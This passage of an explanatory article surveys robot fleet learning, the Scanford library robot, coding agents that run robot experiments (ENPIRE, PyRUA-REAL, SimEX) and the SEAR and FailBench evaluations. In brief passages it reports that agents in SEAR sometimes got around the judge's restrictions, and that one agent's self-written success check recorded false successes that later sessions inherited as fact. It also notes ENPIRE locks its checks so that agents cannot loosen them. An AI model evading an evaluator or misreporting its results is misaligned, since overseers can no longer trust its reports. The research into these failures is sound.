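Amin and colleagues also found, in tests with T-shirts and shorts, that a policy did better when it learned from the robot's own attempts as well as from demonstrations and corrections. Two other ways of learning from the same episodes produced much lower throughput. All the tests took place where the robots had practised, so they measure how well a policy masters a particular job, not how it would do in an unfamiliar café. The fall in box-folding speed after the first round also shows why a company should test each new policy before releasing it, rather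 than installing every update automatically.

### Does more experience keep helping?

Fleet operators often hope for a cycle in which more robots produce more data, the data improves the robots, and better robots attract more customers. The newest results support the first two steps. In *Learning while Deploying* (2026), 16 two-armed robots shared one policy for eight tasks, including restocking groceries and jobs that took three to five minutes. The policy improved as it learned from the robots' own attempts and from interventions, reaching an average success rate of 95%. The long jobs improved most.

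*Learning from Fleet Experience* used experts only to train the initial policy, through demonstrations and interventions. In later rounds, people only marked each episode as a success or failure and reset the scene. When an attempt failed, the system took up to three seconds of the recording from just before the end. It then searched the fleet's successful episodes for moments with similar camera images and joint positions, and typically picked the ten best matches. The policy trained on those moments more often than on the rest, and it never copied the failed movements. For example, if one robot fumbled a phone while sliding it into its packaging, the policy would train more on recordings of other robots completing that step successfully.

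After training with 96 robots, the policy packed a phone in 98.3% of 120 trials, compared with 79.2% before. The policies for all five tasks succeeded in 93.3% to 99.2% of trials on two robots that had collected no training data. Larger fleets generally produced better policies, but every robot practised for the same length of time, so larger fleets also collected more data. The experiment can't show whether 96 robots working for one day would produce a better policy than 24 robots working for four days. Something in the fleet broke down every 22 minutes on average, but the system restarted individual robots without stopping the others and lost only 1.3% of total robot time to faults.

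An earlier study, *So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?* (Mirchandani, Belkhale and colleagues, 2024), reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. The team collected over 100 hours of autonomous data and ran more than 10,000 real-world trials. They trained policies on a few human demonstrations, let the policies practise, added the successful attempts to the training data and trained again. Across two real and five simulated tasks, this typically raised success rates by 10 to 20 percentage points. The gains usually levelled off as the data grew, and in a few cases the extra data made the policy slightly worse. Further rounds of practice helped on some tasks, but those gains mostly levelled off too. Adding a few human demonstrations often improved the policy more than adding ten times as many autonomous episodes.

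Filtered practice eventually teaches a policy little that is new. Suppose a policy picks up a mug 90% of the time when the mug is on the left of the table and 10% of the time when it is on the right. After 100 attempts on each side, it has 90 successes from the left and 10 from the right. If engineers add only the successes to the training data, nine-tenths of the new data show the policy doing what it could already do. When Mirchandani and colleagues had people record new demonstrations from starting positions where the policy had failed, the policy improved more than it did with the same number of demonstrations from random positions. Letting the policy practise from those positions gave no extra benefit.

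They also found that autonomous practice still needed a lot of human help. They first wanted a robot to fold socks, but it succeeded in only about 30% of its attempts, and a program trained to recognise a properly folded sock was wrong 10% to 20% of the time. If the program misjudges 15% of both successes and failures, then in 100 attempts it accepts about 25 real successes and 11 failures, so about 30% of the attempts the robot learns from as successes are actually failures. The researchers switched to hanging an oven mitt on a hook. About once every 100 attempts, the mitt fell out of reach or got stuck, until they tied a string to it so that the robot could pull it back. The mitt also seemed to lose its shape during a day of handling, and the success rate of an unchanged policy fell over several hundred attempts. They ended up using rigid objects.

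These findings are compatible with the newer ones because the studies tested different things. Mirchandani and colleagues trained a small policy from scratch for each task, sometimes from as few as two demonstrations, and mostly learned from successes alone. RECAP starts from a model already trained on data from many robots, and it also learns from bad movements. *Learning from Fleet Experience* trains only on successful movements, as the 2024 study mostly did, but it starts from a much better policy and uses failures to choose which successes to train on. This combination is probably what makes practice worthwhile, though no experiment has yet tested the parts separately.

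Nobody has shown that the gains continue indefinitely. A policy that succeeds in 118 of 120 trials has almost no room left to improve on that test, so the value of more data could only show on harder tasks. Even when more data keeps helping, each improvement tends to require more data than the last. If ten times as many episodes halve the failure rate, then going from 1,000 to 10,000 might cut it from 20% to 10%, but reaching 5% would take another 90,000. Whether the extra episodes are worth collecting depends on how expensive they are. The 2024 comparison was about human effort. RECAP's test of autonomous data doesn't show whether the robot's own attempts help more than demonstrations that take the same effort to collect, because the researchers removed the attempts without replacing them with such demonstrations.

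### Repetition and forgetting

Robots at work mostly repeat the same tasks. A fleet that packs the same phone all day produces thousands of nearly identical episodes, and storing more of them improves the policy very little. *Learning from Fleet Experience* addresses this by choosing moments related to recent failures. Mirchandani and colleagues tried a simpler idea in simulation, giving more weight to unusual moments. This helped when there were few or a moderate number of human demonstrations but hurt slightly when there were many. Their tests also suggested that engineers could often discard much of the autonomous data without making the policy worse.

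A second problem is forgetting. Training changes the same network that stores everything the policy learned earlier, so a month of practice at folding boxes can make it worse at folding shirts. Luo and colleagues describe a common protection called *replay*, in which engineers mix stored data from old tasks into the new training so that the policy stays good at both. This is one reason to keep old episodes even if the policy has nothing new to learn from them.

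RECAP avoids some forgetting by retraining the original, broadly trained model in every round on all the data collected so far for the task, instead of continuing from the latest version. The researchers found that this stopped the policy from drifting over several rounds. The method also produces a separate policy for each task, so a company with fifty tasks would have to train, test and store fifty policies. *Learning while Deploying* keeps a single policy for all eight of its tasks. Specialist policies can also help train a general one. RoboCat, an earlier system from Google DeepMind, adapted a policy to a new task and then used it to generate training data for the next general version.

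### From one robot body to another

Two robots of the same model can usually share a policy, although worn grippers and slightly different camera positions make this less reliable than copying a program between two computers. Sharing a policy between robots with different bodies is harder. A command that sets six joint angles won't work on an arm with seven joints. A two-fingered gripper can't reproduce a movement that relies on a thumb, and a camera on the wrist gives a different view from one on the head.

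The policy's knowledge of the world should transfer more easily between robots. It can recognise a portafilter, or plan to add coffee before water, whatever arm it controls. This is why companies train their base models on many kinds of robot and then adapt them to one. Describing movements relative to the gripper, as Xiaomi does, also helps. Physical Intelligence has studied transfer from videos of people to robots, and reports that this transfer emerges when its models are trained at larger scale.

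It is much less clear whether improvements from deployment carry over to other types of robot. If a thousand warehouse robots learn to recover from a slipped grasp, the recovery may depend on the friction and shape of their gripper. Luo and colleagues give the example of a fix that stops working once somebody replaces the gripper. The search in *Learning from Fleet Experience* compares joint positions directly, so it makes sense only among robots with the same joints. RECAP's practice rounds used one type of two-armed station. A good test would adapt the policies from before and after deployment to a second type of robot, with the same amount of adaptation for each, and compare their performance. Without such tests, a company can't assume that a large fleet of one robot model gives it a head start with the next.

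### Scanford: a library robot that improved a reading model

Robots can also collect data for models that don't control movement. The clearest example is Scanford, a library robot that Grannen and colleagues ran in Stanford's East Asia Library. Checking every book there takes five librarians about nine months, so the library can do it only once every 10 to 15 years. Most of the books are in Chinese, Japanese or Korean, and many have faded or damaged labels, which makes them hard for a vision-language model to read.

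The robot was an arm on a wheeled base. It drove along an aisle in steps of 30 centimetres, and at each stop the arm lifted a camera to every shelf in turn. Long rows of identical shelves confuse ordinary navigation software, so the robot used a laser scanner to find the shelves on either side and kept itself in the middle. A vision-language model called Qwen2.5-VL then listed the title and call number of every book in each picture. (A call number is the code on a book's spine that fixes its place on the shelf.)

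Those lists contained many mistakes, and training the model on them would have reinforced those mistakes. The library's catalogue solved much of this problem. Before the model read a picture, the system gave it the catalogue entries for that part of the library, so it only had to match a worn label to one of a limited number of books. Afterwards, a program compared the model's answers with the catalogue's spelling and checked that neighbouring books were in the right order. It kept a picture only if the answers agreed closely enough with the catalogue.

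The catalogue supplied the wording of the titles, but it was not enough to label the pictures because some books were on loan or stored elsewhere. The photographs were needed to show which books were present. Of 8,232 pictures, 5,019 passed the check and did not have to be labelled by hand. However, the rejected pictures were probably the hardest to read, which would have made them especially useful for training.

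The robot worked for four hours a day on ten days over two weeks and scanned 2,103 shelves. The researchers then trained the model on the accepted pictures and tested it on library pictures that it had not trained on and on two public collections of difficult text:

| Test | Before | After | Google's Gemini, for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying library books (71 pictures) | 32.4% | 71.8% | 43.7% |
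| Reading difficult English text (644 images) | 24.8% | 46.6% | 30.7% |
| Reading difficult Chinese text (500 images) | 30.8% | 38.0% | 3.4% |

The paper also gives the first score as 32.0%, but 23 of the 71 pictures is 32.4%. The true gain could be several points higher or lower than 39 because the test used so few pictures, from only ten shelves, but it is clearly large. The improvement on English is more surprising, because most of the library's books were not in English. The model seems to have become better at reading blurred, hidden or oddly angled text in general.

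Most of the improvement came from the first hour and a half of data, about 1,350 pictures, and the scores then levelled off. Pictures of more shelves in the same library evidently added little new information. Scanford showed the same pattern that Mirchandani and colleagues saw in robot policies, even though the catalogue gave Scanford better labels.

The librarians estimated that the robot's work would have taken them 18.7 hours. The robot took 40 hours but mostly worked alone. People had to step in 26 times, for less than five minutes each, or just over two hours in total at most. Twelve of those interventions happened on a single day, when the robot reached unusually low shelves that its laser scanner probably had trouble detecting. These figures leave out the time the researchers spent building and programming the robot, which would matter less if it also scanned other libraries.

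### Can robot data improve general language models?

Scanford shows that data from a working robot can improve a general vision-language model at something other than the robot's job. The evidence is narrow, because the researchers tested only reading, on a fairly small model with seven billion parameters. They compared it with models that had received no additional training, but not with the same model trained on 5,000 ordinary photographs of text. A person walking the aisles with a phone might have produced equally useful data. The robot took thousands of pictures cheaply while doing a job the library wanted done. Grannen and colleagues leave language models to future work.

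When the data are robot movements rather than photographs, knowledge has mostly passed from other models to the models that control robots. RT-2 used knowledge from the web to improve a robot, and later VLAs do the same. Their developers worry that training on movements will damage what the language model knows. In the model behind RECAP, a separate part of the network produces the movements. It can use information from the rest of the network, but a barrier stops its training from altering the rest. The developers also mix images and text from the web into the training. In May 2025, Physical Intelligence presented a training method that it said would preserve this internet-scale knowledge. These measures protect a language model from robot data, but they provide no evidence that the data make it better at anything besides controlling robots.

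Robot records could teach a language model physical details that text rarely includes, such as how hard someone has to push to close a stiff drawer, or which way a stack of boxes falls when the bottom one slips. A model trained on millions of such events might predict the results of physical actions better and so plan better for the robots it directs. Or it might learn only the quirks of particular grippers and cameras. To find out, researchers could train two copies of a language model with the same amount of computing, replacing a small part of one copy's ordinary data with robot records, and test both on physical questions that involve no robot. RECAP's experiments measured only how well robots did their tasks, and Scanford's measured only reading, so neither comes close to answering this question.

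## Coding agents that run experiments on a robot fleet

With a method such as RECAP, engineers still decide how to train the policy and what to try when a new version falls short. In ENPIRE, which NVIDIA, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley presented in June 2026, coding agents do most of that work. The agents command real robots, read the resulting records, change the training code and try again, so the same system directs robots and uses their data to train AI.

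A coding agent fixing a website can rerun its tests in seconds, as often as needed, from exactly the same starting state. Li and colleagues list what a physical test also needs: an explicit criterion for success, an account of how much results vary between trials, a reset procedure, a budget for trials, limits on unsafe commands, and a statement of what the agent can observe. Much of the work in ENPIRE is supplying these before the agents start experimenting.

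### Building the reset and the success check

*ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie et al., 2026) splits the process into two stages. In the first, people and coding agents prepare a task together. In one task, the robot inserts pins into holes four millimetres wide. A person records a few minutes of successful and failed insertions and specifies how accurate and how fast the success check has to be. An agent then writes a program that distinguishes success from failure. For pins, the agent settled on a check that combines how well the pin lines up with the hole in the camera image, how low the gripper is, and the estimated force. For threading a zip tie, it used two camera views because a loose strap can look fastened from a single view.

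The agent also writes the program that resets the task. When the task is to plug a graphics card into a motherboard, the program finds the board in the camera images, grips the card, pulls it out and carries it back to a parking position. It reads the force on the gripper to detect slipping. Where possible, the reset leaves the robot just before the hardest part of the task, for example with a pin already hovering over the hole. The policy then practices the part that needs precision, but a high success rate also mostly reflects that part rather than the whole task.

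Two safety measures let the robots run unattended. If an arm leaves its permitted region, the attempt counts as a failure and the reset begins. The gripper has a force limit, so if a part is misaligned, the robot stalls instead of breaking it.

Once these programs are finished, the agents can use them but not edit them. Otherwise, an agent told to raise the success rate could do so by loosening the check.

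### Eight stations and a shared code history

The second stage runs without human help. Each of the eight stations has two six-joint arms, cameras, a workstation with one graphics processor, and its own coding agent. The agent's goal is to succeed in 50 consecutive episodes. It can write a control program by hand, train a neural network by imitation or reinforcement learning, or combine these methods. It can also look up research papers for ideas, has unrestricted internet access, and runs commands without asking a person to approve each one.

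The agents share their work through Git, which programmers use to track and merge changes to code. Each agent starts a branch (its own line of changes) from the same training code and uploads its code and results. It reads the other branches and copies what worked. If the agent at one station finds a better way to train, the other seven can adopt it within the same session.

In one pin-insertion run, the agents worked through more than 70 ideas, a few of which produced most of the improvement. The most useful idea kept the reinforcement-learning policy close to the movements it had learned by imitation, which raised the team's average best success rate by 10.8 percentage points. Two later changes, one to the amount of data per training step and one to the robot's controller, added about one point each.

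The language models don't change during this process. Only the code, the trained policy and the agents' notes persist. After the pin task, the researchers had the agents summarise what they had learned. They then gave the summary, without the old data and policies, to agents starting the graphics card task. Those agents also reached a high success rate.

### What the 99% means

Xiao and colleagues report a 99% success rate on pin insertion, zip-tie cutting, and Push-T, in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block into a marked position. An episode counts as a success if the robot completes the task within eight retries.

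The 99% success rate allows up to eight retries, so it isn't comparable to a success rate for single tries. A robot that succeeded on only 40% of its tries would also reach 99% with eight retries if each try were independent, because it would fail nine times in a row only 1% of the time ($0.6^9 \approx 0.01$). Real retries aren't independent, since the policy can use observations from a failed try, or a bad first push can leave the block somewhere awkward. Xiao and colleagues chose the measure to include recovery, which is reasonable if the goal is to get the pin into the hole.

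The result also depended on the agent. The researchers first asked three agents to solve Push-T by writing control programs: OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.7, and Kimi Code, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, running Kimi K2.6. In simulation, Codex and Claude Code reached 95% in about two hours, and Kimi Code took twice as long. All three succeeded there, but two failed on the real robots.

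The researchers blame friction and other conditions that vary between trials and between robots. This variation makes the block harder to push and experiments harder to interpret. A program that works 60% of the time will succeed four or fewer times, or eight or more, in about a third of ten-trial tests. An agent that relies on one such test can easily discard a good change or keep a useless one. For the later tasks, the researchers encouraged the agents to train neural networks as well as write programs.

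According to The Decoder's *Nvidia research shows robots that train themselves through AI coding agents*, Codex did best in most cases. Some of its lead may come from the harness. On an easier version of Push-T, Codex with GPT-5.5 was fastest, but Codex with Opus 4.7 was the least efficient combination, behind Opus 4.7 in Claude Code.

### Less waiting, more robot-hours

Adding robots made the research faster, though by much less than the number of robots would suggest. Techzine's *AI agents take over robot training at Nvidia* gives a time for four agents, which fills in the middle row for Push-T:

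| Robots, each with an agent | Time to reach the target | Speed-up | Robot-hours used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 5 hours | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | About 3 hours | 1.7 | 12 |
| 8 | About 2 hours | 2.5 | 16 |

Eight robots would have needed less than 40 minutes if the work had divided perfectly. Similarly, for pin insertion, going from one robot to eight cut the time from over 90 minutes to about 40 but raised total robot time from roughly 1.5 hours to 5.3. The exact ratios are not very reliable, because these times are approximate and finding a good idea is partly luck.

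Xiao and colleagues propose two measures to explain where the effort goes. The first is *robot utilisation*, averaged over the fleet:

$$\text{robot utilisation} = \frac{\text{time the robot spends running experiments}}{\text{total research time}}$$

A robot that moves for 15 minutes in every hour has a utilisation of 25%. It stands still while its agent reads logs, writes code or waits for the language model to answer. Utilisation fell as the team grew, because each agent spent more of its time summarising the other branches.

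The second measure is *token utilisation*, the number of tokens the agents use per minute. It grew roughly in proportion to the team up to four agents, then rose sharply at eight. Reading other agents' work probably accounts for much of that jump. In a team of four, each agent can read three other agents' branches, which makes 12 pairs of reader and branch. A team of eight has 56 such pairs, nearly five times as many.

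Eight agents also use more tokens in total than one agent to produce a finished policy. On pin insertion, they took a little under half as long but used more than eight times as many tokens per minute, so the total was more than about 3.6 times as high.

A lab may still find this worthwhile, because robots that would otherwise stand idle overnight cost little extra to run. NVIDIA's Jim Fan says researchers now mainly review what the agents produced overnight, according to Techzine. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, notes in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that larger teams sometimes reach a better final score, probably because they explore more solutions. But a company with a thousand robots couldn't expect to speed up research a thousandfold by giving each one an agent. It would probably do better to run many small teams on different tasks.

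### PyRUA-REAL: keeping the programs that work

In *PyRUA-REAL* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, November 2026), agents wrote control programs and saved the useful parts for later tasks. They started with a pair of robot arms, cameras and low-level movement commands, and had to calibrate the cameras and write the controllers themselves.

A "researcher" agent decides what each experiment should achieve and when to give up on it. An "engineer" agent writes the code, runs the robot and diagnoses failures. If the engineer keeps adjusting a method that isn't working, the problem goes back to the researcher, which can choose another method. The system stores facts about the workspace, records of failures and their causes, and reusable code.

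In one failure, the left gripper used up six extra attempts without catching a towel. The agent compared the table height in its records with the height that the wrist camera measured. The recorded value was 25 to 35 millimetres too high, so the program had been stopping the gripper above the towel. The agent switched to the camera's measurement, and in the next run the gripper caught the towel on its first descent.

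For seven of eight tasks, the system eventually produced programs that run without calling a language model. The first success took 1.5 hours for collecting blocks in a bowl and 45 hours for Push-T. One ENPIRE robot needed about five hours for Push-T, but its agent started with a working reset and success check. The robots and targets also differed, so the times aren't directly comparable.

Wang and colleagues report an average success rate of 91.1% across eight tasks. This figure pools attempts from many versions of each program, including early ones, so it doesn't measure how reliable the final versions are. It also includes plugging in an Ethernet cable, which the program failed to do in all four attempts on its own and did in 10 of 17 attempts when GPT-6 Astra made decisions between movements. The other seven tasks average about 96%.

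Programs often kept improving after their first success. The median time to stack five blocks and take them down again fell from 285 to 156 seconds, and the share of successful cycles rose from 88.7% to 98.7% between two later stages of development. A finished program is also much faster than an agent that writes its code during the task. In a separate timing test, the stacking program took about 3 minutes per cycle, while the agent took 13.7 minutes, including 10.6 minutes of thinking. These times exclude the hours spent developing the program, so it saves time overall only if the robot will repeat the task.

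The team also tried adding a third agent to inspect each program before it ran on the robot. The median wait between one result and the next trial was 16.9 minutes with the reviewer and 3.4 minutes without. On a task of putting disks on a peg, the reviewed phase lasted 45 hours without a confirmed success. After the team removed the reviewer, the first success came within three hours of the first grasp test. The later phase may have benefited from what the agents had already learned, so the difference can't all be attributed to the reviewer. Even so, checking every program before it runs clearly slows the work, and a lab in a hurry will be tempted to skip the check.

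In the simulated *RoboDojo* tests, PyRUA-REAL's finished programs averaged about 84%, compared with 22% for GPT-6 Astra on its own. The size of the lead is uncertain because the paper's text gives much lower scores than its results table for three of the five task groups. Using the scores in the text would reduce the 84% average to about 71%.

### SimEX: trying repairs in simulation first

ENPIRE and PyRUA-REAL both use hours of robot time. *SimEX* (Hu, Martín-Martín and colleagues, September 2026) uses about ten minutes per task because it moves most of the experiments into a simulator. Its team included researchers from Amazon.

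The agent first builds a rough simulation of the workspace from a photograph, a description of the objects and a library of 3D shapes. It then invents tasks, varying things like the weight and position of objects, until it finds one that its programs can't do. It fixes that weakness and retests its programs on some older tasks to make sure they still work. Four copies of this process run in parallel for 20 rounds each, and each can use ideas from the others. This produces a toolbox of functions with written notes on their limits. When a task arrives, a language model takes about 30 seconds to write a program that uses the toolbox.

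The toolbox then gets five trials on the real robot. After each one:

1. The system runs the same program in the simulator.
2. If the simulated robot behaves differently in a way that matters, the agent corrects the simulator.
3. The agent writes several possible repairs, typically four, each based on a different explanation of what should change.
4. It tests them in the simulator and picks one, or keeps the old version, for the next real trial.

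After the five trials, SimEX moved four plates into a container in 10 of 10 attempts, folded a towel in 8 of 10, and scanned and put away two objects in 8 of 10. The best of four alternatives succeeded in only 3 of 30 attempts at the same tasks. It was a version of ENPIRE that the SimEX team rebuilt to write control programs and learn from five real trials. The result suggests that five trials are far too few without a simulator. It doesn't show that SimEX is better than the original ENPIRE, which runs for hours and can train neural networks.

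To find out which parts mattered, the team ran many more tests in which a second, different simulator stood in for the real robot. SimEX averaged 85% on the scanning tasks. Its average fell to 58% when the agent repaired its toolbox without trying the repairs in simulation, and to 24% when it practised a fixed set of tasks instead of inventing its own. Although a stand-in simulator is easier to work with than a real robot, these gaps are large.

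SimEX saves robot time by using more computing. On the scanning tasks, each of the four copies spent an average of 5.4 hours thinking, and the agent spent another half hour between the real trials. That is probably a good trade for a lab with one expensive robot. Less time on the robot also gives untested code fewer chances to damage something.

### Letting agents design the robot too

In all three systems, the agent has to work with the robot it is given. *RoboBuilder* (Nehme, Nam and colleagues, 2026) let coding agents design the robot's body as well, using motors, brick-style parts and one type of 3D-printed part. The robots had to cross obstacles such as a wall, a gap or a rope.

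Fifteen designs passed in a simulator built from public data about the parts, but none crossed the real course. The team then had an agent correct the simulator using measurements and videos of real runs. After that, 66% of the designs that passed in simulation also worked in reality. At the two easier difficulty levels, the share was 73%, and it rose to 93% after the agents watched videos of their failures and redesigned the robots.

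### What people still do

| System | Before the experiments | During and after them |
|---|---|---|
| ENPIRE | Build the stations, record examples of success and failure, guide the reset and safety limits | Keep the fleet running and review results |
| PyRUA-REAL | Set the goal and describe the objects and positions to cover | Give occasional hints and review some steps |
| SimEX | Photograph the workspace and describe the objects | Reset the scene after each trial and watch the robot |
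| RoboBuilder | Choose the obstacles and parts, and measure parts when the agent asks | Build and test each robot and judge the videos |

The physical work is the hardest to hand over to agents. RoboBuilder's agents ran more than 16,000 simulations, while people spent about 240 hours building, repairing and testing 135 robots.

Hints from people can also help. PyRUA-REAL's agents got better at a simulated pick-up task after a person suggested an image-recognition model the agents had overlooked. Another time, a person helped an agent that kept steering around a nonexistent obstacle. But when nobody was available to help with disks that were hard to grip, the agent worked out how to push them to where they were easier to grip, and later reused this method in another task.

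ENPIRE comes closest to running by itself, but "without human intervention" describes only its second stage. Xiao and colleagues treat the set-up as one-time work but don't report how many hours it took, and they thank five people for operating the fleet. If an engineer needs a week to prepare a task that the agents then solve in two hours, preparation is still the bottleneck. Agents that could prepare their own tasks, including a success check that people can trust, would speed up this kind of research more than extra robots would.

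## How to tell whether a robot or its agent has improved

Success rates in ENPIRE, PyRUA-REAL and SimEX all rose over hours of work. An agent that learns from its failures would produce this rise, but so would one that learns nothing and keeps the best of repeated attempts. Suppose an agent working from scratch writes a successful program one time in five. If it makes three independent attempts and keeps the best, its chance of having a successful program rises from 20% after the first attempt to about 49% after the third ($1 - 0.8^3$).

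*SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists five explanations of this kind and tests for each. SEAR, which the company Luma AI released in October 2026, is both a harness for agents that improve robots and a benchmark for measuring whether they do.

| Other explanation | How it raises the score | SEAR's control |
|---|---|---|
| More attempts | The agent keeps the best of many tries | Compare one long session with the best of three sessions a third as long |
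| Familiar tasks | The test scenes closely resemble the practice scenes | Test on unseen starting positions, then on changed scenes, new tasks and a new simulator |
| Hidden simulator information | The program reads facts that a real robot would have to sense | Have a separate judge run the finished program, with the test scenes out of the agent's reach |
| Luck | One run happens to go well | Repeat the whole run three times |
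| A larger budget | The agent gets more time | Give each condition the same development time |

Many published results have the problem that they come from testing on familiar tasks. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) points out that LIBERO, a popular set of simulated household tasks, often uses nearly identical scenes for training and testing. The researchers built a benchmark of 120 new simulated tasks and tested policies trained only on data from real robots. The best one succeeded 28% of the time.

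A larger budget can be hard to notice in simulation, because the simulated world can stop while the model computes. Luo and colleagues cite an evaluation of GPT-6 Astra on *RoboDojo* in which 8 to 76 seconds of robot movement took an average of 55 minutes of computing. Giving the model more steps raised its score without adding any simulated time.

### How SEAR tests an agent

SEAR used seven language models. Five worked on 330 simulated tasks and three on five physical tasks, with Claude Opus 5 in both groups. In total, the agents ran for more than four years.

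In the main simulated tests, an agent has one hour per task to write a control program, or two hours per task in the hardest group, which comes from RoboLab. During that time, it can run the program, see what went wrong and revise it. The harness then freezes the program and passes it to the judge, which runs it from ten starting positions the agent has never seen and ignores the program's own reports of success. Agents sometimes found ways around the judge's restrictions, so the separation between agent and judge wasn't perfect.

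Some runs also kept a *library* of code and written notes, which the agent carried from each finished task to the next. The language model itself never changed. The comparison therefore splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{S_{\text{library}} - S_{\text{short}}}_{\text{total gain}} = \underbrace{(S_{\text{long}} - S_{\text{short}})}_{\text{one long session}} + \underbrace{(S_{\text{library}} - S_{\text{long}})}_{\text{saved experience}}$$

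Here $S_{\text{short}}$ is the success rate of the best of three short attempts, $S_{\text{long}}$ that of one long session without a library, and $S_{\text{library}}$ that of a long session with one. On the RoboLab tasks, four of the models scored as follows (the fifth, DeepSeek V4 Flash, could not finish because its provider retired it):

| Model | Best of three 40-minute attempts | One two-hour session | Two-hour session with a library |
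|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1% | 61.9% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48.5% | 46.9% | 42.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 6.4% | 30.1% | 51.9% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 21.1% | 18.3% | 20.3% |

Kimi K3 gained 23.7 percentage points from the longer session and another 21.8 from its library. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly worse with one long session than with three fresh starts, and worse still with a library.

The advantage of one long session over several short attempts seems to depend on how soon a model first succeeds. GPT-5.6 Sol typically had its first success after 21 minutes, well within a 40-minute attempt, so three attempts gave it three good chances. Kimi K3 needed 88 minutes, and most of its short attempts ended before it had submitted any program. A long session therefore helps when the task is hard for that model, but restarting works about as well on easier tasks.

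Luck also made a large difference. Two runs of DeepSeek V4 Flash with the same set-up finished 20.9 points apart. On RoboLab, the best of three full two-hour sessions scored 17 points higher than a single session, at three times the cost. A developer who reports only the best run can therefore show a bigger gain than most of the libraries in SEAR provided.

### When saved skills help and when they hurt

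Wang and colleagues compared runs with and without a library for 25 combinations of model and task group:

| Success without a library | Average gain from the library |
|---|---|
| Above 80% | 0.9 points |
| 30% to 80% | 12.0 points |
| Below 30% | 3.0 points |

A model that already succeeds more than 80% of the time has little to gain from a library of saved skills. One that rarely succeeds saves few useful skills and often fails to reuse those it does save. Models in between benefit more, because they can solve a problem on one task and need the same solution on another. For example, Kimi K3 had to put a banana and a Rubik's cube in a bowl. Without a library, its program brought the gripper's fingers down on top of the banana and failed all ten tests. It succeeded in all ten when it used a skill saved from an earlier banana task, which found the fruit's long axis and pinched across it.

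These averages could still partly reflect luck, so the team checked how often a run with a library beat a model's earlier results, and how often another run without one did. Runs with a library did so 8 to 10 percentage points more often. But among the cases where the model had some success without a library, its average score rose on 511 with one and fell on 354. Some of those falls are noise, but an overall gain can hide tasks that the older version did better.

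The library's contents also matter. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 46.9% on RoboLab with no library, 42.4% with its own, 55.7% with Kimi K3's and 60.6% with Opus 5's. GPT-5.6 Sol had mostly saved procedures for locating particular objects, and it kept adjusting old thresholds after they had failed in a new scene. The better libraries held general routines for gripping and controlling the arm.

A mistake can spread through a library in the same way. In one set of runs, the agents had to practise without a judge. One Opus 5 agent wrote its own success check and tuned it on 16 episodes, only three of which were failures. The check later reported success in 699 episodes and was wrong in 91% of them. In 637 of these episodes, the robot stopped without trying another grasp because the program treated the task as finished. The agent recorded the false result in its notes as a fact, and every later session inherited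 it. That run scored 4.6%, while two others with the same set-up scored 15.5% and 23.6%.

### Practice scenes and new scenes

Even real learning may not carry far. Wang and colleagues tested Opus 5's programs at increasing distances from what the agent had practised:

| Test | Average success |
|---|---|
| New starting positions for a practised task | 87.8% |
| The same task with a changed scene or a hardware fault | 59.7% |
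| A new task in the same simulator | 33.3% |
| A new task in a different simulator | 28.7% |

For the last two rows, the agent first explored scenes without knowing the tasks, then wrote a program once it saw the instruction.

The choice of test can also change which method looks better. When the researchers moved the main camera, Opus 5's programs fell to 9% because they still converted image positions to table positions as if the camera hadn't moved. A VLA that an Opus 5 agent had trained kept 69%. Under faults that left the camera in place, the programs held up at 90%.

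The physical tests used two robot arms and five tasks: putting a banana in a bowl, pushing a T-shaped block into position, standing a cup upright, stacking blocks and spelling "SEAR" with letters. Agents started with an empty library and practised each task for up to 12 hours, resetting the scene themselves. On every task except stacking, practice ended early after ten successes in a row. An operator then set up ten new scenes per task and ran the frozen program once on each.

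Six practice runs reached ten successes in a row, but only one of the six resulting programs succeeded on all ten new scenes, and two succeeded on only four each. A streak of ten is fairly weak evidence, since a program that works 80% of the time has about an 11% chance of succeeding on ten attempts in a row. But the main problem was that the agents' own resets rarely produced hard starting positions. In Opus 5's practice with the T-shaped block, only 10 of 64 starts required turning the block by more than 90 degrees, compared with 6 of the operator's 10 starts.

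Agents also turned single incidents into permanent rules. Claude Fable 5.1 limited the arm's reach to 0.49 metres, which was correct when the gripper pointed straight down. Tilting the gripper by 15 degrees would have extended the reach to 0.56 metres. Two of the operator's scenes had letters beyond the 0.49-metre limit, and the program failed on both. Across all three models, 87 of the 116 failed or partly successful tests ended at a limit, rule or motion that the agent itself had chosen.

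The way a model controls the robot can matter more than any of this practice. The team also had two models practise and then work live, choosing commands from new camera images during the test:

| Model | Frozen program | Acting live |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70.2% | 66.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 41.4% | 88.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 35.6% | Not tested |

These scores give half credit for partial success and count the height of the tower in the stacking task. GPT-6 Astra more than doubled its score when acting live, partly because it could use new images to detect and correct mistakes. Fable 5.1 wrote scripts for nearly everything even when it was allowed to act live, so its two scores were similar.

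A live episode took a median of 12.8 minutes of robot time, compared with 3.8 for a frozen program. The frozen program can make more than three attempts in that time, so it may be the better choice if failures do little harm. The physical results come from one practice run per model in each mode, and the live tests used only five scenes per task. The 47-point gap for GPT-6 Astra is large enough that acting live probably did help, but its exact size is uncertain. Because of this gap, a company comparing this month's agent with last month's has to test both in the same mode.

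### When the judge is wrong

For all these comparisons, someone or something must decide whether each attempt succeeded. People are slow and expensive, so robotics teams increasingly use a vision-language model to judge the recording. They may use the result to measure a policy, reward the policy or choose its training data.

Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026), in *FailBench*, tested how reliable these answers are. They collected 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources, 12 of them using real robots, and kept the original labels. Three-quarters of the failures had happened naturally, whereas many earlier tests relied on failures that researchers had staged or created by editing a recording. The team then gave the recordings to 13 detectors and measured their *balanced accuracy*:

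$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{share of successes judged correctly} + \text{share of failures judged correctly})$$

A detector that always outputs "success" scores 0.5, the same as guessing. The best detector, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 0.77 across the sources. Five detectors built to spot robot failures did worse than every general-purpose model except the smallest.

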